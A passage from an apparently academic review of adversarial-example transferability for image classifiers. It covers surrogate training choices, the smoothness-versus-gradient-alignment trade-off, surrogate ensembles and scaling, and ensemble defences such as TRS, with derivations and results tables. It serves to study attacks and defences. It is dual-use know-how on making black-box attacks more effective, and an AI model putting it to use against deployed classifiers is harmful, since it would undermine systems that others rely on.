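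| Ordinary, to the end | 57.4% | 17.7% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 71.0% | 19.8% |
| Slight adversarial training | 63.7% | 49.9% |
| RFN | 86.3% | 48.7% |

RFN beat early stopping by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 29 on ImageNet. The largest gain was 46 points, on a ResNeXt-50. Such a large $\rho$ lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so better classification can't explain RFN's success. The gains were much smaller on very different architectures. Attacks from RFN surrogates fooled ViT-B, a vision transformer, only 4.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% for attacks from the slightly robust surrogate.

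An older explanation for why early stopping helps transfer is that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, so an early copy relies more on robust features. Gubri and colleagues tested this with Ilyas and colleagues' altered CIFAR-10 training sets, one with mostly robust features and one with mostly non-robust features. If this were right, a surrogate trained on the non-robust set should keep improving as it learns more of the features it needs. Instead, surrogates trained on either set peaked in the middle of training and then got worse. Early copies of a surrogate trained on the original images were also the best at attacking targets trained on either set. Neither altered set contains only one kind of feature, but these results make it hard to explain the benefit of early stopping by a simple shift from robust to non-robust features.

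### Slightly robust surrogates

Adversarial training changes the surrogate more drastically, and its effect on transfer depends on the size of the perturbations used in training. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon used ResNet-50s as surrogates, each trained to resist perturbations up to a different Euclidean norm. They made targeted adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet images with a maximum-norm budget of 16. The table shows how often the target model gave the chosen wrong label.

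| Target | Ordinary surrogate | Trained at 0.1 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

For every convolutional target tested, success peaked when the surrogate's training budget was about 0.1. A more robust surrogate worked better for the transformers, ViT and CLIP. CLIP was trained to match images with captions rather than as an ordinary classifier.

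A training budget of 0.1 is tiny: for a 224-by-224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, it corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.07 on the 0-to-255 scale. Resistance to such small changes offers no real protection against an attack with a budget of 16, but it evidently changes the surrogate's gradients enough to improve transfer. The attack already used several kinds of averaging, through momentum, randomly transformed images and a blurred gradient, and slight robustness added to the gains from these.

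Springer and colleagues propose that the rise and fall depends on which features the surrogate uses. A slightly robust network, they suggest, uses features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, while a very robust one does not use many of the fragile features that ordinary targets use. To test the overlap, they perturbed images until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to them as it did to an unrelated image, and checked whether the target also represented the two images similarly. For VGG-16, the average cosine similarity between the two representations was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with one trained at 0.1, and 0.33 again with one trained at 5.

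The best surrogate depends on the target. If very robust surrogates do badly because they don't use fragile features, they should do better against targets that don't use those features either. Springer and colleagues found this when they attacked networks adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 3. Targeted examples from an ordinary ResNet-50 failed against these networks, and the success rate rose substantially as the surrogate became more robust.

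### Smoothness against similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, describe the same rise and fall as a trade-off. They argue that adversarial training helps transfer by smoothing the surrogate's loss surface, but also harms transfer by turning the surrogate's gradients away from the target's. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, averaged over images, where a smaller value means a smoother surface. They measure similarity by gradient alignment.

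The link with smoothness follows from the training objective. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point within a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of each image. If the image sits at a local minimum of the loss surface, the linear term vanishes and

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Training therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the budget. Real training images rarely sit exactly at a minimum, in which case the objective penalises the size of the input gradient as well.

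Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. As the training budget rose from zero, curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, while alignment with ordinary targets kept falling. A small budget therefore makes the surrogate much smoother with little loss of alignment, but raising it further reduces alignment and adds almost no smoothness.

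This result and Wu and Zhu's finding that smoothing raises alignment can both hold, because the methods differ. Averaging over noise filters the surrogate's gradient without changing the function it has learned, while adversarial training changes which patterns the network learns. Alignment at the original image also describes only the start of an attack. A smoother surrogate can begin with a slightly worse direction and still do better, because its gradient stays useful over a longer distance.

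To explain the loss of alignment, Zhang and colleagues propose that adversarial training moves the training data away from the data that the target learned from. They tested this with four common ways of altering training data:

- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels.
- Cutout hides part of the image.
- Label smoothing moves some of the probability in the label from the correct class to the others.

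Cutout reduced alignment the least, slightly on CIFAR-10 and almost not at all on ImageNette. The other three, which all alter the labels, reduced it considerably on both datasets.

They also tried penalties that smooth the surrogate without altering its data. Two of these act in input space, penalising the size of either the loss gradient or the gradients of the network's raw class scores. SAM acts in weight space. The table shows how often a VGG-16 target misclassified images perturbed on each surrogate, with an attack budget of 8.

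| Surrogate's training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 28.7% |
| CutMix, strongest setting | 15.7% | 8.9% |
| Label smoothing, weakest setting | 44.8% | 13.2% |
| Adversarial training | 82.7% | 52.1% |
| Penalty on loss gradient | 93.2% | 62.5% |
| Penalty on score gradients | 91.3% | 68.5% |
| SAM | 94.1% | 58.7% |
| SAM plus penalty on score gradients | 96.6% | 76.6% |

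Label smoothing gives the clearest evidence that smoothness alone isn't enough for good transfer. It made the surrogate smoother on both datasets, yet transfer fell sharply, as the trade-off between smoothness and alignment predicts when alignment drops too far. The input-space penalties produced the smoothest surrogates and large gains in transfer, which supports the claim that smoothness helps.

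SAM's results help explain why flatness in weight space matters to an attack that doesn't change the weights. SAM smoothed the input surface much less than the input-space penalties did, particularly on CIFAR-10, but attacks from its surrogates still transferred about as well or better there. Zhang and colleagues found that SAM surrogates aligned better than ordinary ones with networks trained by every method they compared. Most of SAM's advantage may therefore come from gradients that are more typical of other networks, and only a little from a smoother loss surface. If so, combining SAM with an input-space penalty should bring both benefits, and the combination does best on both datasets in the table.

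These findings qualify the earlier claim by Demontis and colleagues that smoother, more strongly regularised surrogates transfer better. But the trade-off between smoothness and alignment doesn't yet predict which surrogate will transfer better. Across 12 untargeted comparisons on each dataset, SAM beat the loss-gradient penalty in 11 on CIFAR-10 and lost to it in 11 on ImageNette. The trade-off can explain either result by giving more weight to alignment in one case and to smoothness in the other. Predicting the result would require knowing how much each counts, which probably depends on the dataset, the target and the attack budget. Zhang and colleagues present the trade-off as a conjecture.

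### Surfaces that only look flat

Low curvature doesn't always mean that an attack has a smoother surface to follow. Take the loss $\ln(1 + e^{-s})$ from the earlier toy classifiers, with a score $s$ that is linear in the input. The largest eigenvalue of its second derivatives is

$$\lambda_{\max} = p(1 - p)\,\|v\|_2^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $v$ is the gradient of the score. When $s = 1$, this is $0.197\,\|v\|_2^2$. Now multiply the score by ten. The squared gradient grows a hundredfold, but $p$ is so close to 1 that the curvature drops to $0.0045\,\|v\|_2^2$ in terms of the original $v$.

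The surface now looks 43 times flatter, though only the model's confidence has changed. The gradient at each input still points in the same direction as before, so the sign attack produces the same perturbation and transfers exactly as well. Comparing the curvature of two surrogates is therefore safer when they are about equally confident.

Flatness in weight space can be similarly misleading. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In these networks, multiplying all the weights and biases feeding a hidden layer by ten and dividing the weights leading out of it by ten changes the curvature with respect to the weights, but leaves the network's function, input gradients and transfer rates the same. Gubri and colleagues' measurements along a single training run are less vulnerable to this problem than a comparison between unrelated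 networks would be. Their tests with SAM are stronger evidence because they changed the training method and measured transfer itself.

### Do robust networks make better surrogates?

Two recent studies seem to disagree about robust surrogates. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) concludes that adversarially trained networks produce more transferable examples than ordinary ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports no consistent correlation between how robust a defended surrogate is and how well its examples transfer.

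These two conclusions could easily both be true, because Awad and colleagues compare robust surrogates with ordinary ones, while the correlation was measured across robust surrogates.

The correlation test is also weak evidence that robustness doesn't matter. Fenaux and colleagues ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under a strong white-box attack, but used only ten of them as surrogates, one from each tenth of the ranking. Across nine attack methods, the correlation coefficients ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. With ten surrogates, a coefficient has to exceed about 0.63 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the test could miss a moderate relationship. A correlation coefficient can also be near zero when transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases, the pattern that Springer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found when attacking ordinary targets.

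The two studies do conflict on another point, a comparison that both report. The table shows the percentage of images that the targets misclassified. The figures from Fenaux and colleagues are averages over nine attacks and use a defended surrogate from the middle of their robustness ranking.

| Study and attack budget | Target | No attack | Ordinary surrogate | Robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
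| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16 | Ordinary | – | 67.1 | 73.4 |
| | Robust | 31–41 | 51.9 | 86.8 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4 | Ordinary | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| | Robust | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8 | Ordinary | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| | Robust | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |

Both studies find, as Springer and colleagues did, that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. Against ordinary targets, Awad and colleagues find a small advantage for robust surrogates, but Fenaux and colleagues find a very large disadvantage.

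Differences in experimental design could account for this. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks with a maximum-norm budget of 2 and attacked with a budget of 16. Fenaux and colleagues took their robust networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences that tests ImageNet networks at a budget of 4 and CIFAR-10 networks at 8, and attacked with those same budgets. Their surrogates were therefore probably more robust than those of Awad and colleagues, which should hurt transfer to ordinary targets, and their ImageNet perturbations were a quarter of the size.

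Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the advantage of a robust surrogate depends heavily on the size of the attack. On ImageNette, at an attack budget of 4, their adversarially trained surrogate misled VGG-16 14.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% for an ordinary surrogate. At a budget of 16, the rates were 96.5% and 61.7%. The gap probably widened because curvature matters more over longer distances, so a smooth surrogate helps most when the attack is large. But the robust surrogate was still ahead at the smaller budget, so attack size alone doesn't explain why robust surrogates did so badly in Fenaux and colleagues' tests. The strength of the surrogates' adversarial training may explain the rest, but neither study varied both the attack budget and the training budget, which would be needed to test this.

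Awad and colleagues used four architectures as surrogates, each in an ordinary and a robust version, so architecture can't explain the difference between the two. Their main results come from a single attack, which averages gradients over 20 progressively darker copies of the image. Fenaux and colleagues tested many more targets and nine attacks, but they didn't match their ordinary and defended surrogates by architecture. Weak attacks don't explain the disadvantage they found for defended surrogates. With Admix, their strongest attack on ordinary ImageNet targets, the error rate was 71.1% from ordinary surrogates and 33.4% from the defended one.

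LGV behaved differently from the other eight attacks. It continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate and collects several versions of it along the way. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV made ordinary targets misclassify 95.5% of images, while no other attack exceeded 33%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training undoes the surrogate's robustness. If so, a robust network is a poor surrogate for ordinary targets only while it stays robust, and an attacker who has its weights can remove that robustness with further training.

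The best surrogate depends on whether the target is robust, so an attacker benefits from knowing which kind of target it faces. Fenaux and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the attacker and defender each choose between an ordinary and a defended network. In 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, the attacker did better when the defender revealed its choice first, but by no more than about one percentage point.

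## Combining surrogates and separating gradients

Averaging a network's gradient over noisy copies of an image leaves some of its quirks. Separately trained networks probably have different quirks, so an attacker can remove more of them by averaging over several networks. Defenders have instead tried training networks so that their gradients point in different directions. Both methods change the gradients themselves, so they can test whether alignment causes transfer, which correlations between existing models can't.

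### Why averaging over networks helps

Suppose that each network's input gradient at some image, scaled to length 1, has a part that all the networks share and a part of its own:

$$g_i = \sqrt{c}\,u + \sqrt{1-c}\,r_i$$

Here $u$ is the shared direction and $r_i$ is the direction specific to network $i$. All these vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. Independent directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Only the shared parts contribute to the dot product of two gradients, so any two networks have a gradient alignment of $c$.

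The attacker now averages the gradients of $k$ surrogates:

$$\bar{g} = \sqrt{c}\,u + \frac{\sqrt{1-c}}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

The shared part keeps its full length. The sum of the $r_i$ has length $\sqrt{k}$, not $k$, because they are at right angles, so the rest of the average shrinks to $\sqrt{(1-c)/k}$. By Pythagoras, the average has length $\sqrt{c + (1-c)/k}$. Its dot product with a new target's gradient is still $c$, which gives

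$$\cos(\bar{g}, g_{\text{target}}) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c + (1-c)/k}}$$

| Number of surrogates | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| $c = 0.02$ | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

While $k$ is well below $1/c$, the alignment grows roughly as $\sqrt{k}$. It can't exceed $\sqrt{c}$, because even a perfect estimate of the shared direction misses the part of the gradient specific to the target. At $c = 0.1$, a perturbation computed from 16 surrogates should have the same first-order effect as a perturbation 2.5 times as long computed from a single surrogate.

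Real networks break these assumptions. Surrogates from one family may share quirks that the target lacks. If their gradients have an alignment of 0.5 with each other but only 0.1 with the target's, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.14 instead of 0.32. The derivation also assumes that all gradients have the same length, but averaging the networks' losses gives more weight to networks with larger gradients. Finally, the derivation covers one step from one image, while most attacks take many steps.

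### Four surrogates against a fifth network

Liu and colleagues tried this in 2016 with the five ImageNet networks whose gradients they had found to be almost orthogonal. They held out one network as the target and ran a 100-step targeted attack on the other four. At each step they computed an update for each surrogate and added the four updates. Their optimiser rescales each update, so the surrogates probably had similar influence, roughly as the derivation assumes.

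The table shows how often the held-out network gave the chosen label. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 31 in both cases. The values in the last column come from the calculation above, using the measured cosines between the networks rather than assuming that they are all equal.

| Held-out target | Best single surrogate | Four surrogates | Estimated alignment of the average |
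|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% | 0.05 |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% | 0.04 |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 0.02 |

The ResNets, which each had two other ResNets among their surrogates, were the easiest targets. GoogLeNet had the lowest estimated alignment and was the hardest, even though random noise caused it to misclassify images more often than any other target. The alignment estimates are rough because they come from heavily rounded cosines for an untargeted loss on unaltered images.

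Better alignment at the start of the attack is probably not the whole explanation. When gradients were averaged in a one-step targeted attack, no model, not even the surrogates, gave the chosen label to more than 1% of the images, because a single step can still reach only a few labels.

A many-step attack can search for a point where all the surrogates give the chosen label. Liu and colleagues mapped a plane containing one such perturbation and found that the four surrogates gave that label in nearly the same region. The region for the held-out target, ResNet-101, was smaller but had almost the same centre. A point well inside the surrogates' common region is therefore more likely to lie inside the target's too.

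Untargeted attacks also improved with four surrogates. At a root-mean-square change of about 17, the held-out networks misclassified 94% to 100% of the images, compared with 61% to 95% with single surrogates and a change of about 23. The gain from a one-step attack was smaller. Four surrogates produced an error rate of about 79% at a size of 17, close to the 82% average for single surrogates at 23.5. Under the linear formula, doubling the alignment should have allowed a perturbation half as long, so the formula overestimates the benefit at these sizes. This attack also averaged the networks' predicted probabilities, which doesn't weight their gradients equally.

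### From one surrogate to sixty-four

A different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, collected 64 public image classifiers to use as surrogates. They attacked seven other networks, including Swin transformers and ConvNeXts, with a perturbation budget of 8 and five different target labels. The success rate roughly followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

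where $T$ is the number of surrogates. Each doubling of $T$ therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. For a given label, $\alpha$ depended on the target's architecture, while $C$ also varied with the details of the attack. With few surrogates, the results varied widely with which networks the team happened to pick.

This rule must fail eventually because success can't exceed 100%. Growth could also level off sooner, and this might not be visible in a test with up to 64 surrogates. In the earlier table, the alignment for $c = 0.02$ rises by 0.03 from 4 to 16 surrogates and by 0.04 from 16 to 64. That is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though the alignment at 64 surrogates is already three quarters of its limit.

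Liu and colleagues (2024) also prove that if surrogates were independent random draws from the population of possible targets, the average loss would approach its best possible value at a rate of $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of surrogates. For cross-entropy, the remaining gap is about $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of input values. With 64 surrogates and a 224-by-224 colour image, the gap would be nearly 1,200, far too large for a realistic loss, so the experiments are nowhere near the limit the theorem describes. They treat the theorem only as a sign of convergence, partly because public ImageNet networks aren't strictly independent.

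More surrogates also helped against defended targets. The team reports gains of more than 20% against adversarially trained networks and more than 30% against DiffPure, which tries to remove perturbations from an image before classifying it. All the surrogates were ordinary networks, which generally do badly against robust targets when used alone. Evidently they do badly partly because of quirks specific to each surrogate.

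With plain averaging, however, the average gradient after ten steps of a momentum attack shrank towards zero as the number of surrogates rose to 30. The team attributes this to conflict between gradients that point in nearly random directions. Some shrinkage is harmless. At $c = 0.02$, the derivation predicts that the average for 30 surrogates has length 0.23 but a better direction than any single gradient. The attack also uses only the signs of the gradient entries, so a shorter average shouldn't by itself slow the attack. Shrinkage is more serious if the part the gradients share disappears too. For its main tests, the team used a method that looks for perturbations where the surrogates' loss surfaces are flat and their gradients agree.

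*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) likewise found that targeted success rose as the number of surrogates increased from 4 to 10 to 20. With 20 surrogates, success was almost perfect within 50 queries. But the attack uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate, so the result doesn't measure transfer alone. It suggests that equal weights are often a poor choice for a particular target.

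### Error, diversity and dependence

*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines transferability error to measure how far an attack falls short of the best possible attack. The error is the average loss across all possible models under the best perturbation within the budget, minus the average loss under the actual perturbation.

For a squared loss, with labels of +1 and −1, the average loss splits exactly into two parts:

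$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[(f_\theta(x) - y)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}_\theta[f_\theta(x)] - y\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\left(f_\theta(x)\right)$$

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Raising either reduces the transferability error, so they advise attackers to choose surrogates that are both strong and diverse. But the variance in the theorem is across all the models the attack might face, and an attacker chooses only the surrogates.

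More variance can also mean fewer successful attacks. Suppose $y = +1$ and every model outputs −0.2 on the perturbed input. All of them are wrong, and the average loss is 1.44. If half the models output 0.8 and half −1.2, the mean output is still −0.2 and the average loss rises to 2.44, but only half the models are wrong. The transferability error and the transfer rate have both fallen.

In practice the variance mattered little. Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks and used up to 18 at once to attack a ResNet-18. The variance was roughly a tenth of the loss during the attacks, and on CIFAR-10 it was sometimes only a hundredth as they added surrogates. The attacks succeeded more often with more surrogates on all three datasets. But they added the fully connected networks before the convolutional ones, so some of the increase may come from surrogates more like the target.

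They also prove an upper bound on the transferability error. One term depends on the surrogates' complexity. For fully connected networks, it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the number of surrogates $N$ and grows with the size of their weights. The other term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{18\gamma M^2}{N}\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}H^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, $\alpha$ is any number above 1, and $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$. $H$ measures how much the surrogates depend on each other and equals 1 if they are independent. If $\ln H$ grows in proportion to $N$, this term stops shrinking, so adding near-copies of the same network may not improve the guarantee.

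The bound supports the advice to use many independent surrogates, but it doesn't predict how well an attack will do. The error can never exceed $M$, yet even with fully independent surrogates and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound's second term alone exceeds $M$ until there are more than 91 surrogates.

### When no perturbation misleads every model

For some sets of models, no single perturbation misleads them all, however the attacker combines their gradients. For example, suppose the input $x = 0$ has the correct class "positive". Model A classifies $x$ as positive when $x > -1$, and model B does when $x < 1$. With a perturbation budget of 1.5, the attacker can move left to mislead A or right to mislead B, but can't do both. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so their average is zero if they are equally long.

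*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) treats such cases as a game in which the defender picks a model from a known set and the attacker picks a perturbation. In this example, the attacker's best strategy is to choose left or right at random, which misleads each model half the time. Attacking the average can be arbitrarily ineffective. In the paper's experiments, however, there was often a perturbation within the budget that misled every model, which suggests that accurate networks don't usually conflict this badly by accident.

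### Why orthogonal gradients aren't enough

A defender could try to create this kind of conflict by training several networks with dissimilar gradients and combining their outputs. If a perturbation misleads one network but not the rest, the combined output may still be correct. *TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) analyses when this should work.

Their bounds depend on smoothness. They call a model $\beta$-smooth if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the input gradient by more than $\beta d$. Suppose that two models are $\beta$-smooth, have gradients no longer than $B$, and never have a gradient alignment above $\bar{S}$. Provided that the Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ is small enough to keep the denominator positive, the probability that a targeted attack makes both models give the target class is at most

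$$\frac{\xi_1 + \xi_2}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are the models' average losses on ordinary data, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either model has for the target class before the attack.

The square root comes from the geometry of attacking two models at once. The best compromise between two gradients with cosine $\bar{S}$ is the direction halfway between them, which has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+\bar{S})/2}$ with each. This is 1 for identical gradients and still 0.71 for orthogonal ones. Even when the gradients are orthogonal, an attacker who can see both models therefore needs a step only 1.41 times as long as for one model to have the same first-order effect on each. In the bound, going from identical to orthogonal gradients lowers the sum in brackets only from 2 to 1.71.

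Transfer also has a lower bound, which Yang and colleagues simplify to $C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, where $\underline{S}$ is the lowest alignment over all inputs and labels. When the attack nearly always works on the surrogate, $k$ is about $\sqrt{2}$ and $C$ is at most 1. The bound can then be positive only if the alignment exceeds 0.5 for every input and label, so it guarantees nothing for typical separately trained networks, whose measured alignments are much lower.

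A toy example shows how two models can have nearly orthogonal gradients and still share their weaknesses. Model F answers "positive" when $x_2 > 0$, and model G when

$$x_2 + 0.01\sin(1000x_1) > 0$$

The gradient of F's score is $(0, 1)$ and that of G's is $(10\cos(1000x_1), 1)$, so the cosine similarity between them is typically about 0.14. But the sine wave moves G's boundary by at most 0.01. At $x_2 = 0.2$, a step of 0.3 along F's gradient causes both models to misclassify the input.

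The linear formula accounts for this. The sine wave cuts the cosine to 0.14 but makes G's gradient about seven times as long, so the product of the two stays at 1. A penalty on the cosine reduces transfer only if something also stops the model from adding such ripples.

### What TRS changed

Yang and colleagues' method, TRS, adds two penalties to ordinary training for each pair of networks in the ensemble. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between their gradients. They use the absolute value because the plain cosine is lowest at −1, where any small change that helps one network harms the other. The second is the largest gradient length that a search finds near each training image.

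The table gives the percentage of MNIST test images that each ensemble classified correctly under white-box attack, with pixel values between 0 and 1. GAL is an earlier method that also reduces the cosine, and DVERGE trains the networks to rely on different non-robust features.

| Training method | One step, budget 0.1 | 50 steps, budget 0.1 | 50 steps, budget 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAL | 35.7 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
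| Cosine penalty alone | 66.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cosine penalty, gradient length at the image only | 91.2 | 73.4 | 30.2 |
| DVERGE | 95.8 | 69.2 | 28.8 |
| TRS | 95.6 | 93.0 | 85.1 |

These figures measure the robustness of whole ensembles, not transfer. Yang and colleagues tested transfer between the networks within each ensemble and found low rates only for DVERGE and TRS. The individual networks were still vulnerable to attacks aimed directly at them.

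The failure of the cosine penalty alone shows that gradient alignment at the training images can't be the whole cause of transfer. Two ordinary networks with dissimilar gradients may be relying on different patterns in the data, which could explain the earlier correlations between alignment and transfer. A penalty can lower the cosine without changing which patterns the networks rely on, much as the sine wave does, and a low cosine then no longer implies low transfer.

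TRS doesn't isolate smoothness as the missing cause, though, because its second penalty penalizes gradient length. Yang and colleagues use it to make the models smoother, but under the linear formula shorter gradients reduce transfer whether or not the surface curves. They report that this penalty contributed slightly more than the cosine penalty and that both were critical. This result fits the linear formula at least as well as an explanation based on smoothness.

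Smoothing reduces transfer here, although smoother surrogates produced more transferable attacks in the experiments described earlier. Both results are consistent with the bounds, because smoothness helps an attacker when the surrogate is well aligned with the target, but strengthens the protection that low alignment provides.

### Searching for a different architecture

*Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (Operiano, Pora and colleagues, 2021) changes the architecture as well as the training. It uses a trained ResNet-34 as a reference and penalises each new network when its gradients have a high cosine similarity with the reference's. Unlike TRS, it uses the plain cosine, which rewards gradients that point in opposite directions.

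Their search keeps a population of four or five networks. It makes two or three altered copies of each by adding, editing or deleting blocks such as convolutions, pooling layers and skip connections. It trains each copy with the cosine penalty, then scores it by the lower of its accuracies on ordinary images and on images perturbed against the ResNet-34. If a copy scores higher than the existing network whose architecture is most similar, it replaces that network.

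The evolved networks were about as accurate as the ResNet-34 on ordinary images and much more accurate on the perturbed ones. Applying the same penalty to a network with the ResNet-34's architecture helped far less. Since both had the penalty, this comparison is stronger evidence than Hwang and colleagues' regression across existing networks that architecture affects transfer. But the search chose the evolved networks partly for their accuracy on perturbed test images, which biases the comparison in their favour.

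Perturbations from other networks are a fairer test. The evolved networks kept their accuracy on images perturbed against a ResNet-18, a VGG, a DenseNet and a SqueezeNet, while the accuracy of the alternatives dropped significantly.

The averaging model suggests a reason. A network can lower its cosine with one reference either by reducing its gradient's component along the shared direction $u$ or by moving against the reference's own direction $r$. The second takes only a small change. At $c = 0.1$, a component of −0.105 along $r$, about 1% of the gradient's squared length, brings the alignment with the reference to zero but leaves it at 0.1 with every other network. The fixed architecture may have moved against $r$ in this way, while the evolved ones may have lost some of the shared direction. Measuring their alignment with the other four networks would test this.

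### Stronger attacks

The cosine penalty alone seemed useful as a defence only against the one-step attack. TRS was much more robust. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of steps further, TRS and DVERGE stayed robust, while GAL got much worse. TRS also kept 82.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.15 under a stronger version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.

An elastic-net attack was more successful, lowering TRS's accuracy on MNIST to 23.3% at one setting and 1.4% at another. This attack balances the size of the perturbation against the chance of success instead of keeping to a fixed budget. Its perturbations may have been larger than those in the table, so this doesn't contradict the results at small budgets.

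Yang and colleagues tested transferred attacks using ensembles of 3, 5 and 8 ordinary networks as surrogates, with 18 attempts per image. On MNIST, TRS had over 85% accuracy at a budget of 0.4, compared with 20.2% for DVERGE. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.06, even TRS, the best defence, had just over 25% accuracy, and the other methods had less than 6%. Eight surrogates is few compared with later scaling experiments, in which attacks on defended networks kept improving as the ensemble grew towards 64.

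## Model capacity, accuracy and transfer

An attacker with only one surrogate must choose its size, and the evidence on which size works best appears to conflict. Wu and Zhu found that perturbations from deeper networks transfer less well, while Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024) found in *Great Minds Think Alike* that wider networks make better surrogates. Demontis and colleagues recommend simple surrogates, but most of their simple models had as many parameters as their complex ones and differed only in regularisation.

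| Study | Main difference between the models | Better surrogate | Easier target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Zhu, on MNIST | Depth, at a fixed width | Shallow | Little difference |
| Demontis and colleagues | Strength of regularisation | Strongly regularised | Weakly regularised |
| Wang and colleagues | Width | Wide | Narrow |

Accuracy complicates the comparison further, because larger models usually make fewer mistakes on ordinary inputs.

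### Accurate surrogates with few parameters

Wu and Zhu attacked two ImageNet networks, vgg19_bn and resnet152, using a range of pretrained surrogates. They excluded surrogates from the target's own family and ran each attack for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 15. The best surrogates tended to have both a low error rate on ordinary images and few parameters. Success rates against vgg19_bn ranged from 19.0% to 53.8%.

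Wu and Zhu suggest that accuracy matters because accurate models all approximate the true boundary between the classes, so their decision boundaries are similar. A less accurate model's boundary differs from these, so its perturbations transfer poorly to an accurate target. The explanation implies that an inaccurate target would be harder to attack from accurate surrogates, but both targets in this experiment were accurate.

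The role of parameter count is harder to establish, because it varies with architecture. The ten surrogates for resnet152 were DenseNets, VGG networks, AlexNet and SqueezeNet. Four of them succeeded 45% to 51% of the time, and the other six only 8% to 15%. The four are probably the DenseNets, since in the earlier comparison of six classifiers the DenseNets fooled resnet101 more than half the time and the VGG networks about 11% of the time. DenseNets have far fewer parameters than VGG networks, but their design is also very different.

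Comparing networks within a family avoids some of this problem. In the same earlier comparison, resnet18 was a better surrogate than resnet101 against three of the four targets from other families, and densenet121 was better than densenet161 against three of four. The larger surrogate did better only when the target was densenet161 or resnet101, the larger networks in their families. The best size for a surrogate may therefore depend on the size of the target, but two pairs of surrogates are too few to establish this.

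Other experiments show that high accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for good transfer. Gubri and colleagues' RFN training lowered the surrogate's accuracy but greatly improved transfer. Hwang and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers were all similarly accurate, yet most attacks didn't transfer between them.

### Depth at a fixed width

Wu and Zhu tested depth separately on MNIST by training fully connected networks with 500 units in every hidden layer and changing only the number of hidden layers. A network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier. The table shows how often a one-step attack succeeded with a perturbation budget of 40 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

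| Hidden layers in surrogate ↓ / target → | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 62.9% | 62.9% | 64.4% |
| 2 | 52.9% | – | 48.3% | 49.4% |
| 4 | 47.3% | 43.1% | – | 44.8% |
| 8 | 31.2% | 29.2% | 29.0% | – |

Transfer success fell steadily as the surrogate got deeper, whichever network was the target. The target's depth made little difference. The surrogate's accuracy can't explain the result, because the best surrogate was a linear classifier, which normally makes several times as many errors on MNIST as a network with hidden layers.

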